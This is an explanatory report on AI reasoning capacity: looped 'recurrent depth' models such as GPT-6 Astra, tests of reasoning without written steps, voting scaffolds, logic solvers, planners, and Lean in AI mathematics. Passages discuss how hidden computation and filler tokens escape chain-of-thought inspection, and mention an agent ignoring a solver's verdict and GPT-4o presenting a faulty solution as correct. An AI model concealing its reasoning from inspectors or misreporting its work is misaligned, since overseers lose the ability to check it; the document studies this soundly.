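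Training was harder. Developers normally train a transformer on every position in a text at once, because no position has to wait for the finished hidden state of the one before. Feeding that state back makes each position wait. Wang and colleagues avoided this by running the model over the whole text two or three times and shifting the hidden states one place to the right between runs. They did this only after most of the usual training was finished. When they used at most two runs, the feedback became unstable once it continued for longer than in training. Using three runs for 3% of the training batches kept it stable through a thousand rounds.

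The resulting models roughly matched ordinary ones trained on one and a half times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) tests a similar design, which passes a state from one of the upper layers to the next token. It also reports better results for the computation used than ordinary transformers of the same depth. A billion parameters is still small, so it is hard to know whether the gains would last in a leading model. If they did, an inspector would still see a normal-looking chain of thought, but the model would also pass information between tokens through a much wider channel. Such a model could still take a million sequential steps over 10,000 tokens, but the sequence would no longer have to pass through the text.

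Looping has gone further in practice, though mostly with few rounds. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third round helped too little to justify the extra computation. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer passes. Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights, but it does not save much computation. In one set of experiments, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training one with a billion. Developers therefore have little reason at present to build models with hundreds of loops.

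In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that recurrent depth, a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, improved the model's performance but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). He also said that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

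OpenAI has not confirmed the looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. In open models, even a doubling of depth would have taken years at the usual pace.

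### What leading models solve without writing

Researchers can test this by telling a model to answer immediately and checking that it produced no reasoning tokens. They often summarise the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes on maths problems without written reasoning, and that the figure was doubling roughly every nine months. Think Fast, a broader set of tests published in June 2026, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a horizon of about three minutes, though the plausible range ran from under one minute to about an hour.

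GPT-6 Astra scored too high on the same tests for them to give a clear estimate of its horizon. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 31 tests that required a very short answer. A curve fitted to all the results put its horizon at two and a half hours, with no upper limit on the plausible range. Leaving out the tests with near-perfect scores gave about nine minutes. Adding ten imaginary tests with much longer problems, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, gave about 19 minutes. The testers guessed 15 to 40 minutes, but a critic pointed out that nobody knows whether Astra would fail those longer tests. Astra may not have a meaningful single horizon, because its scores vary so much between kinds of task.

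| Test, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Time horizons also don't separate two reasons a problem might take a person half an hour. It might need many steps in sequence, or it might need a lot of knowledge and many separate small checks, which a model can do in parallel. Rohan Subramani tried to isolate the sequential steps with questions that chain facts together. One question was to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake. Astra got it right in all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did.

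In another series of questions, accuracy fell as the chain of steps got longer. The model had to identify the inventor an airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. When the question named Belgrade, Astra was always right and Sol was right 30% of the time. When it described Belgrade only as the last capital city down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol zero. When it also replaced the Danube with a description that began from Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20%. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps, including some that need fairly obscure facts, and Sol two or three.

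This was an informal study of 24 questions, and a model can sometimes guess the end of a chain without following it. Another test, which used randomly generated sums, had this problem. At first Astra could handle about four times as many operations as Sol. The tester then found that Astra was sometimes using statistical shortcuts to predict the result, and wrote new versions that made the shortcuts harder to use. Astra's lead over the other models shrank but was still large, at about a factor of three.

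Subramani suggests that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can do so much more because looping gives it several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers and lets it carry forward much more than one token's worth of information. OpenAI's explanation was that the model is more intelligent, which Subramani finds unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must carry out the extra steps. Both may be partly right. Depth limits how much a model can compute, but earlier models probably used little of that capacity, so better training could improve performance a great deal without adding depth. In that case, an inspector would learn more from a direct test than from a developer's assurance about depth.

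Even meaningless text can improve a model's answers. Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points when the testers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition maths problem. Filler like this gives an ordinary transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel, though it cannot lengthen the chain of steps. Reading the filler would not show an inspector how the model got its answer.

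A long software task or a mathematical proof takes far more than four or five steps, and the models tested so far still need to write things down to do work that long. But agents are becoming able to plan more between one written line and the next, and some harmful decisions may not need much planning.

### Getting a long chain right

Being able to take a million steps is of little use if one wrong step ruins the job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

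Voting helps enormously. If the scaffold asks the model three times at each step and takes the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two of the three votes are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 74%, for three times the cost.

The calculation depends heavily on the votes being independent. Suppose each vote is still right 99% of the time overall, but on one step in a thousand, misleading instructions cause every copy of the model to make the same mistake. The chance of finishing then drops from 74% to about 29%, and no number of extra votes could raise it above 37%, because voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes.

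In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested the idea on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which Apple's researchers had seen models break down at eight rings. Eight rings take 255 moves. Meyerson's team used 20, which take 1,048,575, and their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. Each call to the model covered one move, and the scaffold repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the team had found that rambling answers were more likely to be wrong.

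If the votes were independent and each was right 99% of the time, this rule would choose a wrong move about once in a million steps, and the system would have about a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle. At 99.8% accuracy, the chance would be about 99%. A perfect run therefore doesn't prove that the votes were independent, but it does show that shared mistakes were extremely rare on this task, since even one per 100,000 steps would almost certainly have spoiled it.

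We shouldn't expect the same from most agents. The prompt gave the model a correct strategy, so it never had to work out what to do, and it needed to know only the position of the rings. The scaffold could check whether two answers agreed by comparing them directly, which is much harder with two paragraphs of legal advice or two ways of fixing a bug. Someone also had to split the job into a million tiny steps beforehand. However, the simple multiplication underestimates ordinary agents, which can notice an error and go back, for instance when their program fails its tests.

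The experiment is strong evidence that a modest model can be reliable over a very long task if the scaffold keeps the state in a fixed format and checks each step. It is weaker evidence that a model should do such a task, because a program of about ten lines can produce every move without a vote.

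## What does an agent gain by handing a problem to a logic solver or a program?

An agent that writes those ten lines and has a computer run them only has to write one correct program, rather than make a million correct moves in a row. Logic solvers help in a similar way with questions about what follows from a set of rules. Both tools are useful when a problem involves a long calculation or a large search, but of little use when the hard part is working out what the words mean. Models also need less of this help than they did in 2023.

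### Translating, solving and reporting

The model first translates the problem into formulas or code. A solver then processes the formulas, or an interpreter executes the code, and the model turns the output back into ordinary language. If the formulas contain a syntax error, the solver returns an error message, and the scaffold usually prompts the model to try again.

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a woman called Karen. She binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that she does not download, and the question is whether it is popular. GPT-4 translated each sentence into a formula, such as "for every x, if x is a Netflix show and x is popular, then Karen binge-watches x". A theorem prover then derived the answer from the formulas. If *Black Mirror* were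 popular, Karen would binge-watch it and so download it, which contradicts the premises, so it is not popular.

A set of formulas is satisfiable if they can all be true together, and premises entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever the premises are. A solver can test for entailment by adding the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a contradiction, as Cyc did with the smiling parent. Testing both the conclusion and its opposite shows whether the conclusion is true, false, or left open by the premises.

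None of this protects against a wrong formula, as the Cyc team found with GPT-3.

### One rule, two refunds

The shop's rule was "Refunds are given within 30 days if the item is unopened or defective". Suppose a customer returns an opened, defective kettle on day 45. The model could put the brackets in either of two places:

```
facts:      days = 45, unopened = false, defective = true

reading 1:  refund if (days <= 30) and (unopened or defective)
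            add "not refund":  no contradiction
            does "refund" follow?  no

reading 2:  refund if ((days <= 30) and unopened) or defective
            add "not refund":  contradiction
            does "refund" follow?  yes
```

Under the first reading, the kettle is 15 days too late. Under the second, the time limit applies only to unopened items, and a defect is enough on its own. The logic is valid under both readings. The second is less natural for this sentence, but a shop could well intend it, because a fault may take more than a month to show.

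The word "if" causes another problem. Under the first reading, the solver has shown only that the rule doesn't grant a refund, not that it forbids one. If the agent asked whether "not refund" follows, the answer would again be no, because the formula gives some conditions for a refund without ruling out others. A scaffold that refuses the refund at this point is treating "if" as "only if". Most people would read a shop's policy that way without noticing, but in a formula the "only if" must be written explicitly.

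Anyone who knows the policy could find the misplaced bracket in the log within seconds, but nothing in the solver's output would prompt them to look.

### Other ways to go wrong

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) examines GPT-4's mistakes in translating problems for a theorem prover. Some translations left out common knowledge. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the translation omitted the fact that Harry is a person. In another problem, GPT-4 used a single symbol for "Nazi German politician", so the prover could not determine whether the man described this way was German.

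Grammatical errors were also common, appearing in 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a much smaller open model. These errors are the least worrying because the solver rejects the formula. Formulas that run but mean the wrong thing are more dangerous. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, all of GPT-4's formulas ran, but about one in six answers was wrong. GPT-4 answered almost 99% of the questions on the same test correctly when it reasoned in ordinary text. Error messages can't fix this kind of mistake. On a harder test, letting GPT-4 revise its formulas raised the share that ran from 80% to 86%, but the ones that ran were no more accurate than before.

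The model can write tests to go with its formulas, as programmers do. *LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) used this method to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from about 75% to 81% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. For the refund rule, one test might check that a defective item returned on day 45 gets no refund. This would catch the second reading, unless the model had misread the rule in the same way when writing the test. Kalyanpur and colleagues acknowledge that formulas can pass every test and still not mean what their author intended.

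Sometimes a solver returns no answer. In a comparison of planning programs discussed below, three of the best each failed to solve at least a third of the problems within 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory.

A model can also ignore a correct result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audited six models that could call tools to inspect images. The models often called a tool and then did not use its output, and a minority of well-judged cases accounted for most of the overall gain in accuracy. The audit was about images, but an agent could treat a solver the same way. It could decide to pay the refund, call the solver, and then pay regardless of the verdict.

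Other models rely on their tools too much. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the models' written reasoning shallower. The more often a model called a tool, the less coherent its reasoning became. So an agent with a tool may get more answers right but explain them less well to someone inspecting its reasoning.

### Where the gain comes from

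Several systems from 2023 established this approach. PAL had a model write a Python program for a maths problem and let the computer run it. Logic-LM chose among four kinds of solver to suit the problem. SatLM used the Z3 solver, and LINC used a theorem prover. With the models of the time, these systems usually did better than a written chain of thought.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, separated planning, in which the model writes the formulas or program, from execution, which produces the answer. After writing its plan, a model either answered immediately, worked through the plan in text, or passed it to a solver or interpreter. Working through the plan in text generally beat answering immediately, and in most cases using a solver or interpreter beat both. They concluded that a chain of thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

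This also explains where written reasoning helps. Sprague and colleagues collected more than 1,200 published comparisons between answering with a chain of thought and answering directly. The chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12 on maths, 7 on logic and less than one on everything else.

Translating a problem into formal language does little good unless a program then runs the translation. When Olausson and colleagues had models write out the logical formulas and then answer without the prover, the models did no better than when they answered directly.

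He and Wang (2025) showed with GPT-4o, in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, that how much a solver helps depends greatly on the kind of problem. Their tests included zebra puzzles, which use clues to establish facts such as who lives in which house and with which pet. Six houses with six features each allow 720⁶ arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A solver tries a value, backs up when it meets a contradiction, and tries another, whereas GPT-4o tended to follow a single line of deduction. The table gives GPT-4o's best score with either Python or Prolog, a programming language designed for logic.

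| Test | GPT-4o, reasoning in text | GPT-4o, with code |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, worked backwards from the answer | 90% | 88% |
| School maths with very large numbers | 69% | 78% |
| Easy zebra puzzles | 78% | 97% |
| Hard zebra puzzles | 9% | 62% |
| Drawing conclusions from facts in ordinary prose | 82% | 27% |

The last row shows the risk of sending every problem to a solver. Its problems needed little searching but depended on unstated connections between the facts, which GPT-4o's formulas left out.

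The way the model writes the code matters too. Without guidance, GPT-4o tended to write a step-by-step procedure for solving the puzzle, and with Python it averaged 38% on the zebra puzzles. The average rose to 72% when He and Wang showed it one example that put each English sentence in a comment above its formal version and left the search to a library. An inspector would probably prefer this style as well, because they could check each formula against the sentence above it instead of following a whole step-by-step program.

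### Do better models gain less?

Results on FOLIO conflict about whether solvers help less as models improve. In the LINC experiments, the prover added 14 percentage points for StarCoder+ and 8 for GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 scored 3 points lower with the prover than without it, a difference small enough to be chance. In Pan and colleagues' system, the gain grew from 3 points with GPT-3.5 to 8 with GPT-4.

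A better model reasons better by itself, which reduces the need for a solver, but it also translates problems into logic better, which makes the solver more useful. Which effect is larger depends on the problem, so the results are less contradictory than they look. On ProofWriter, an artificial test with simple sentences and long chains of deduction, LINC still added 26 points for GPT-4.

All these models are now old, even those in recent papers. GPT-4o came out in 2024, well before He and Wang's paper. *SymbolLKG* (2026) reports that its solver system averaged 79% on five logic tests, against 70% for a chain of thought. But the chain-of-thought scores match, to two decimal places, those that Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023. The comparison therefore does not show how much a solver would help a model from 2026.

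*Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) tested agents in a deduction game, with and without a table that tracked the remaining possibilities. The table improved their play overall and reduced unsupported deductions, though GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models, made wrong deductions at about the same rate with or without it. The table also helped agents that didn't have it. When only a minority of the players had the table, the group's final accusations were almost as accurate as when everyone did.

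Developers publish more recent scores with and without tools, like the Grok 4 chart that Marcus cited. But the tools often include web search as well as code, so these scores combine the benefits of looking up information and running code. The trend is much clearer in planning.

### Planning puzzles and the replies to Apple

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as loading a parcel, driving to London and unloading it. Programs called planners have done this for decades. They need a formal description of when each action is possible and what it changes.

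Early language models were very bad at planning. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that such models could not plan by themselves, and proposed a system called LLM-Modulo, in which the model generates a plan and separate programs check it and send back any faults. A plan has to pass every check before anyone uses it, so the system is as reliable as its checkers, even if the model is unreliable.

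*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, seemed to support this pessimism. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles without letting them run code. Besides the breakdown at eight rings on the Tower of Hanoi, it found that models did no better when the prompt contained the correct method. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Performance also varied strangely between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be together.

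The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-ring puzzle, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described the reply as a joke filled with errors. But one of its criticisms was correct and important. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution.

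Lawsen also blamed limits on answer length, which is less convincing. The moves for eight rings take only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, and the models were allowed 64,000. Some answers did cut the list of moves short, with a note that this was to save space. That could explain some of the failures, but not the wrong moves.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on the River Crossing puzzle. Without tools, it failed with five pairs, which is solvable, and it sometimes declared such puzzles logically impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first strategy was wrong, but it simulated the crossings, found the mistake and switched to another. GPT-4o also had Python and could have checked its work the same way, but it ran a faulty strategy from start to finish and presented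 the result as a solution.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave Python to four open models. All four then solved the Tower of Hanoi in every attempt, with up to 13 rings. Without Python, none solved it with nine, even when they wrote a program and worked out its output themselves. As with the logic formulas, the benefit came from running the code.

Some of the other results in the paper are hard to accept. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved River Crossing four times out of five at every size up to 13 pairs, using Apple's boat sizes, but puzzles with seven or more pairs have no solution with those boats. Either the boats were larger or the scoring was wrong. No model solved even the smallest version of a checker-jumping puzzle, though a basic search program can.

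### Models against planners

Together these replies show that code helped the models of early 2025 with a task they were bad at. Within a year or so, the best models needed that help much less. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, from stacking blocks to routing lifts, and gave them to models and planners. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan they produced.

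To test whether the models relied on the meanings of words like "truck" and "drive", the researchers also replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner.

| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
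| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA when problems used ordinary names but fell well behind when the names were random, so it depended partly on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly depended on them. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised the original problem despite the random names, for instance by identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban from the structure of the rules, so it may have remembered useful strategies. But on the four kinds of problem it never recognised, it solved 134 with random names and 141 with ordinary ones, so memory can't account for much of its performance there.

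Many of the plans were also long. Several had more than 200 steps, and one valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729. These results make it hard to argue that an agent needs a planner to plan, or that the Apple study had found a permanent limit.

There are still good reasons to use a planner. LAMA solved 34 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Planners typically find their answers in seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of expensive chips. Planners are also still far better at finding the shortest possible plan. But the problems in this study were already written in a planner's formal language. In most real jobs, someone would have to write that description first, with all the risks shown in the refund rule example.

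A model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, so the study still needed a checker and counted only the plans that passed. Kambhampati's argument for outside checkers therefore still holds, even though models have become much better at planning than he expected.

### Has ordinary code replaced special solvers?

An agent that can run Python can do arithmetic, simulate a puzzle or search through possibilities without a dedicated logic system. It will probably write Python better than a logic language, because models have seen so much Python in training. GPT-4o made far more syntax errors in Prolog when it had no example to follow. Even with an example, it averaged 59% on the zebra puzzles in Prolog and 72% in Python.

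However, the winning Python programs called a constraint solver from a library, so the solver still did the search. Z3 can also be called from Python. General code execution has therefore reduced the need to build a separate system around each solver, as Logic-LM and LINC did, but it hasn't made the solving methods obsolete.

An agent can sometimes avoid a search by finding a general method. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote programs that each solved a whole class of planning problems, with automatic help finding bugs. This works only where a simple method exists. GPT-4 correctly reported that Sokoban has none, but it failed to recognise that Slitherlink, a puzzle about drawing a loop on a grid, has none either. An agent that makes this mistake could spend a long time debugging a program that can never work, when it should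 have called a planner.

### Small models and elaborate scaffolds

A small model with a tool can outperform a much larger model without one. CodeLlama, with 13 billion parameters, averaged 35% on He and Wang's zebra puzzles when it used Python, while GPT-4o averaged 28% when reasoning in text. In the LINC experiments, StarCoder+ with a theorem prover beat GPT-4 with a chain of thought by 10 percentage points on ProofWriter. In both cases, the small model only had to translate fairly simple sentences, and the solver did the work that grows with the size of the problem.

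It is harder to say what an elaborate scaffold adds, and the leaked code of Claude Code could not settle it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds on the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, open models much weaker than Claude. In the simple scaffold, the model called web search, Python and a file reader directly. In the elaborate one, it planned the work, delegated each piece to a sub-agent with one tool, and kept the results in a structured memory. In every row below, the main model reasoned in text before acting.

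| Model and scaffold | General assistant tasks | Science questions | Competition maths | Multi-step lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no tools | 9% | 50% | 37% | 6% |
| 8B, simple scaffold | 22% | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| 8B, elaborate scaffold | 23% | 59% | 55% | 14% |
| 32B, no tools | 12% | 61% | 45% | 9% |
| 32B, simple scaffold | 23% | 60% | 45% | 15% |

On the assistant tasks and the lookups, having tools mattered much more than how the scaffold organised them. The elaborate scaffold helped a lot with science and maths, enough for the small model to match or beat the large one on maths. It helped only if the main model reasoned first. With written reasoning switched off, the 8B model scored 20% on maths in both scaffolds and did slightly worse on the assistant tasks in the elaborate one. Once the main model was reasoning, the size of the sub-agents hardly mattered. Replacing the 8B sub-agents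 with 1.7B ones left the score on assistant tasks unchanged.

The elaborate scaffold changed both the delegation and the memory, so the study can't show which of them helped. It is also unclear how far the result applies to leading models, which already plan much better than these two.

Tools did not always help. On the science questions, the simple scaffold lowered the 8B model's score. Żywot and colleagues attribute the drop to indiscriminate searches whose results overrode facts the model had learned in training. The 32B model with no tools had the best science score in the table.

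## Did AI need theorem provers to solve hard mathematics?

Formal tools should be most likely to help in mathematics, where the problems are already precise and software such as Lean can check every step of an argument. In 2024 the leading AI system for olympiad problems wrote all its proofs in Lean. A year later, systems that wrote proofs in ordinary prose had overtaken it. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the company describes using Lean only after the agents had a proof.

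It would be easy to conclude that provers no longer matter. But people use a proof assistant for at least three purposes, and a system can do without it for one while relying on it for another:

- Guiding the search. The system tries a step, and Lean's response shows whether the step is valid and what is left to prove.
- Supplying reward in training. The system attempts many problems, and training reinforces whatever led to proofs that passed the check.
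- Checking a finished proof, however its author found it.

A model could be trained with Lean for months and then be tested without it. Lean can also check a finished proof by a mathematician who has never used it.

### How AlphaProof worked

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean for all three purposes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, notes that DeepMind built the system around Lean from the start.

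In Lean, a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, which are the statements still to prove, and each tactic either fails or replaces a goal with easier ones. In outline, a proof that two even numbers have an even sum might run like this:

```
given:     a is even, b is even
goal:      a + b is even

tactic 1:  write a as 2k and b as 2m
goal:      2k + 2m is even

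tactic 2:  offer k + m as half of the sum
goal:      2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

tactic 3:  simplify both sides
goals:     none left
```

Finding a proof therefore resembles a game in which the goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and an empty list is a win. AlphaProof adapted the method of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It worked in four stages:

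1. A language model translated about a million maths problems from ordinary language into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but that did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement to prove or disprove.
2. For each statement, a neural network suggested tactics and estimated how promising the resulting positions were. A search program explored the best ones, and Lean ran every tactic.
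3. Whenever the search reached a complete proof or disproof, the network trained on it. The improved network could then solve harder problems, which gave it more proofs to learn from.
4. When a test problem was too hard, the system generated a large number of variants, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption. It trained on those in the same way until it could prove the original.

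Training needed no human graders, and a persuasive but invalid proof received no reward. This matters because reinforcement learning is good at finding whatever a lenient grader will accept.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which paired a language model with a symbolic geometry program, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts.

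They did not work under exam conditions, though. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and that the computation took two to three days. If the experts had mistranslated a problem, the system might have proved a different statement from the one the examiners set.

### The turn to ordinary language

On the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people marked the proofs. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet, so neither Lean nor code could have guided its search. The Olympiad certified only Google's result because OpenAI had not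 officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Systems that wrote their proofs in Lean also did well that year. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, proved five of the six problems, as many as OpenAI and Google had each solved. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved four by the deadline, which was silver-medal standard, and a fifth afterward. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that people had to rewrite the questions in a form these systems could use. Aristotle also did some of its reasoning in ordinary language, drafting arguments and breaking them into smaller claims before proving them in Lean.

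That December, Axiom Math's prover solved all 12 problems of the Putnam, a very hard exam for undergraduates, in Lean. It finished eight within the exam time, according to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the first problem took 110 minutes, seven million tokens and 652 lines of Lean. Unlike AlphaProof in 2024, this system could translate a problem into Lean by itself.

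By the 2026 Olympiad, the exam had become too easy to distinguish between the approaches. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, got a perfect score with its model dots-note-3.0 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The article also says that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math and reported 42 points for all four. His test was informal, but it fits the other results.

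Some researchers now combine prose and Lean. For the 2026 problems, *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasoned informally, wrote a Lean proof, and had a separate judge compare the two. The judge rejected a solution if the Lean proof left out part of the informal argument. In *MechGeo* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 helped translate the geometry problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a 569-line Lean proof in about 82 minutes. The translation allowed certain points to lie on the edge of a triangle, while the original problem required them to be strictly inside. This change was safe because a proof of the more general version also proves the original.

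Lean was probably necessary for the best olympiad results of 2024, but a year later models clearly didn't need it during the exam. One likely reason is that models have far more mathematical prose than Lean to learn from. A prose argument can also skip routine steps that a formal proof has to spell out.

### Navier–Stokes

Olympiad problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages, whereas the Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years. The equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed would grow without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. It would accept a proof either that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth (versions A and B) or that some smooth flow, under a smooth outside force,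 breaks down (versions C and D).

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved C and D. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the unsolved ones. The agents ran on an internal model considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

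OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof in their prompts. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put those ideas in follow-up prompts to steer the group that eventually succeeded.

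That group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. The centre shrinks as it speeds up, so the speed grows without limit while the energy stays finite. The hard part was making several terms in the equations become enormous yet cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

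The agents sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, out of about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise the proof and verify it in Lean.

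It is unclear whether Lean helped the agents find the proof. OpenAI says the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but doesn't say whether they ran code for this problem or had Lean available. TechSpot reported that the agents produced a formal proof in Lean, but OpenAI mentions Lean only when describing what happened after the 88 hours. OpenAI also calls the proof analytical, which suggests that the finished argument doesn't rest on numerical calculation, though the agents may have run numerical experiments along the way. OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained the model, so it is also unclear whether Lean supplied some of the reward.

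The account establishes only that Lean was used to check the proof. That check was valuable in itself because OpenAI published the formal proof, so anyone can run it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work but cannot rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models.

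### Lean after the fact

OpenAI has used Lean to back up other results. In the summer of 2026, it gave an internal version of Astra ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade, and published solutions with Lean versions. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each solution cost less than $2,000 in tokens. However, OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success.

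OpenAI reports that formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, which suggests that turning a proof into Lean had become a fairly routine last step, at least for this kind of mathematics.

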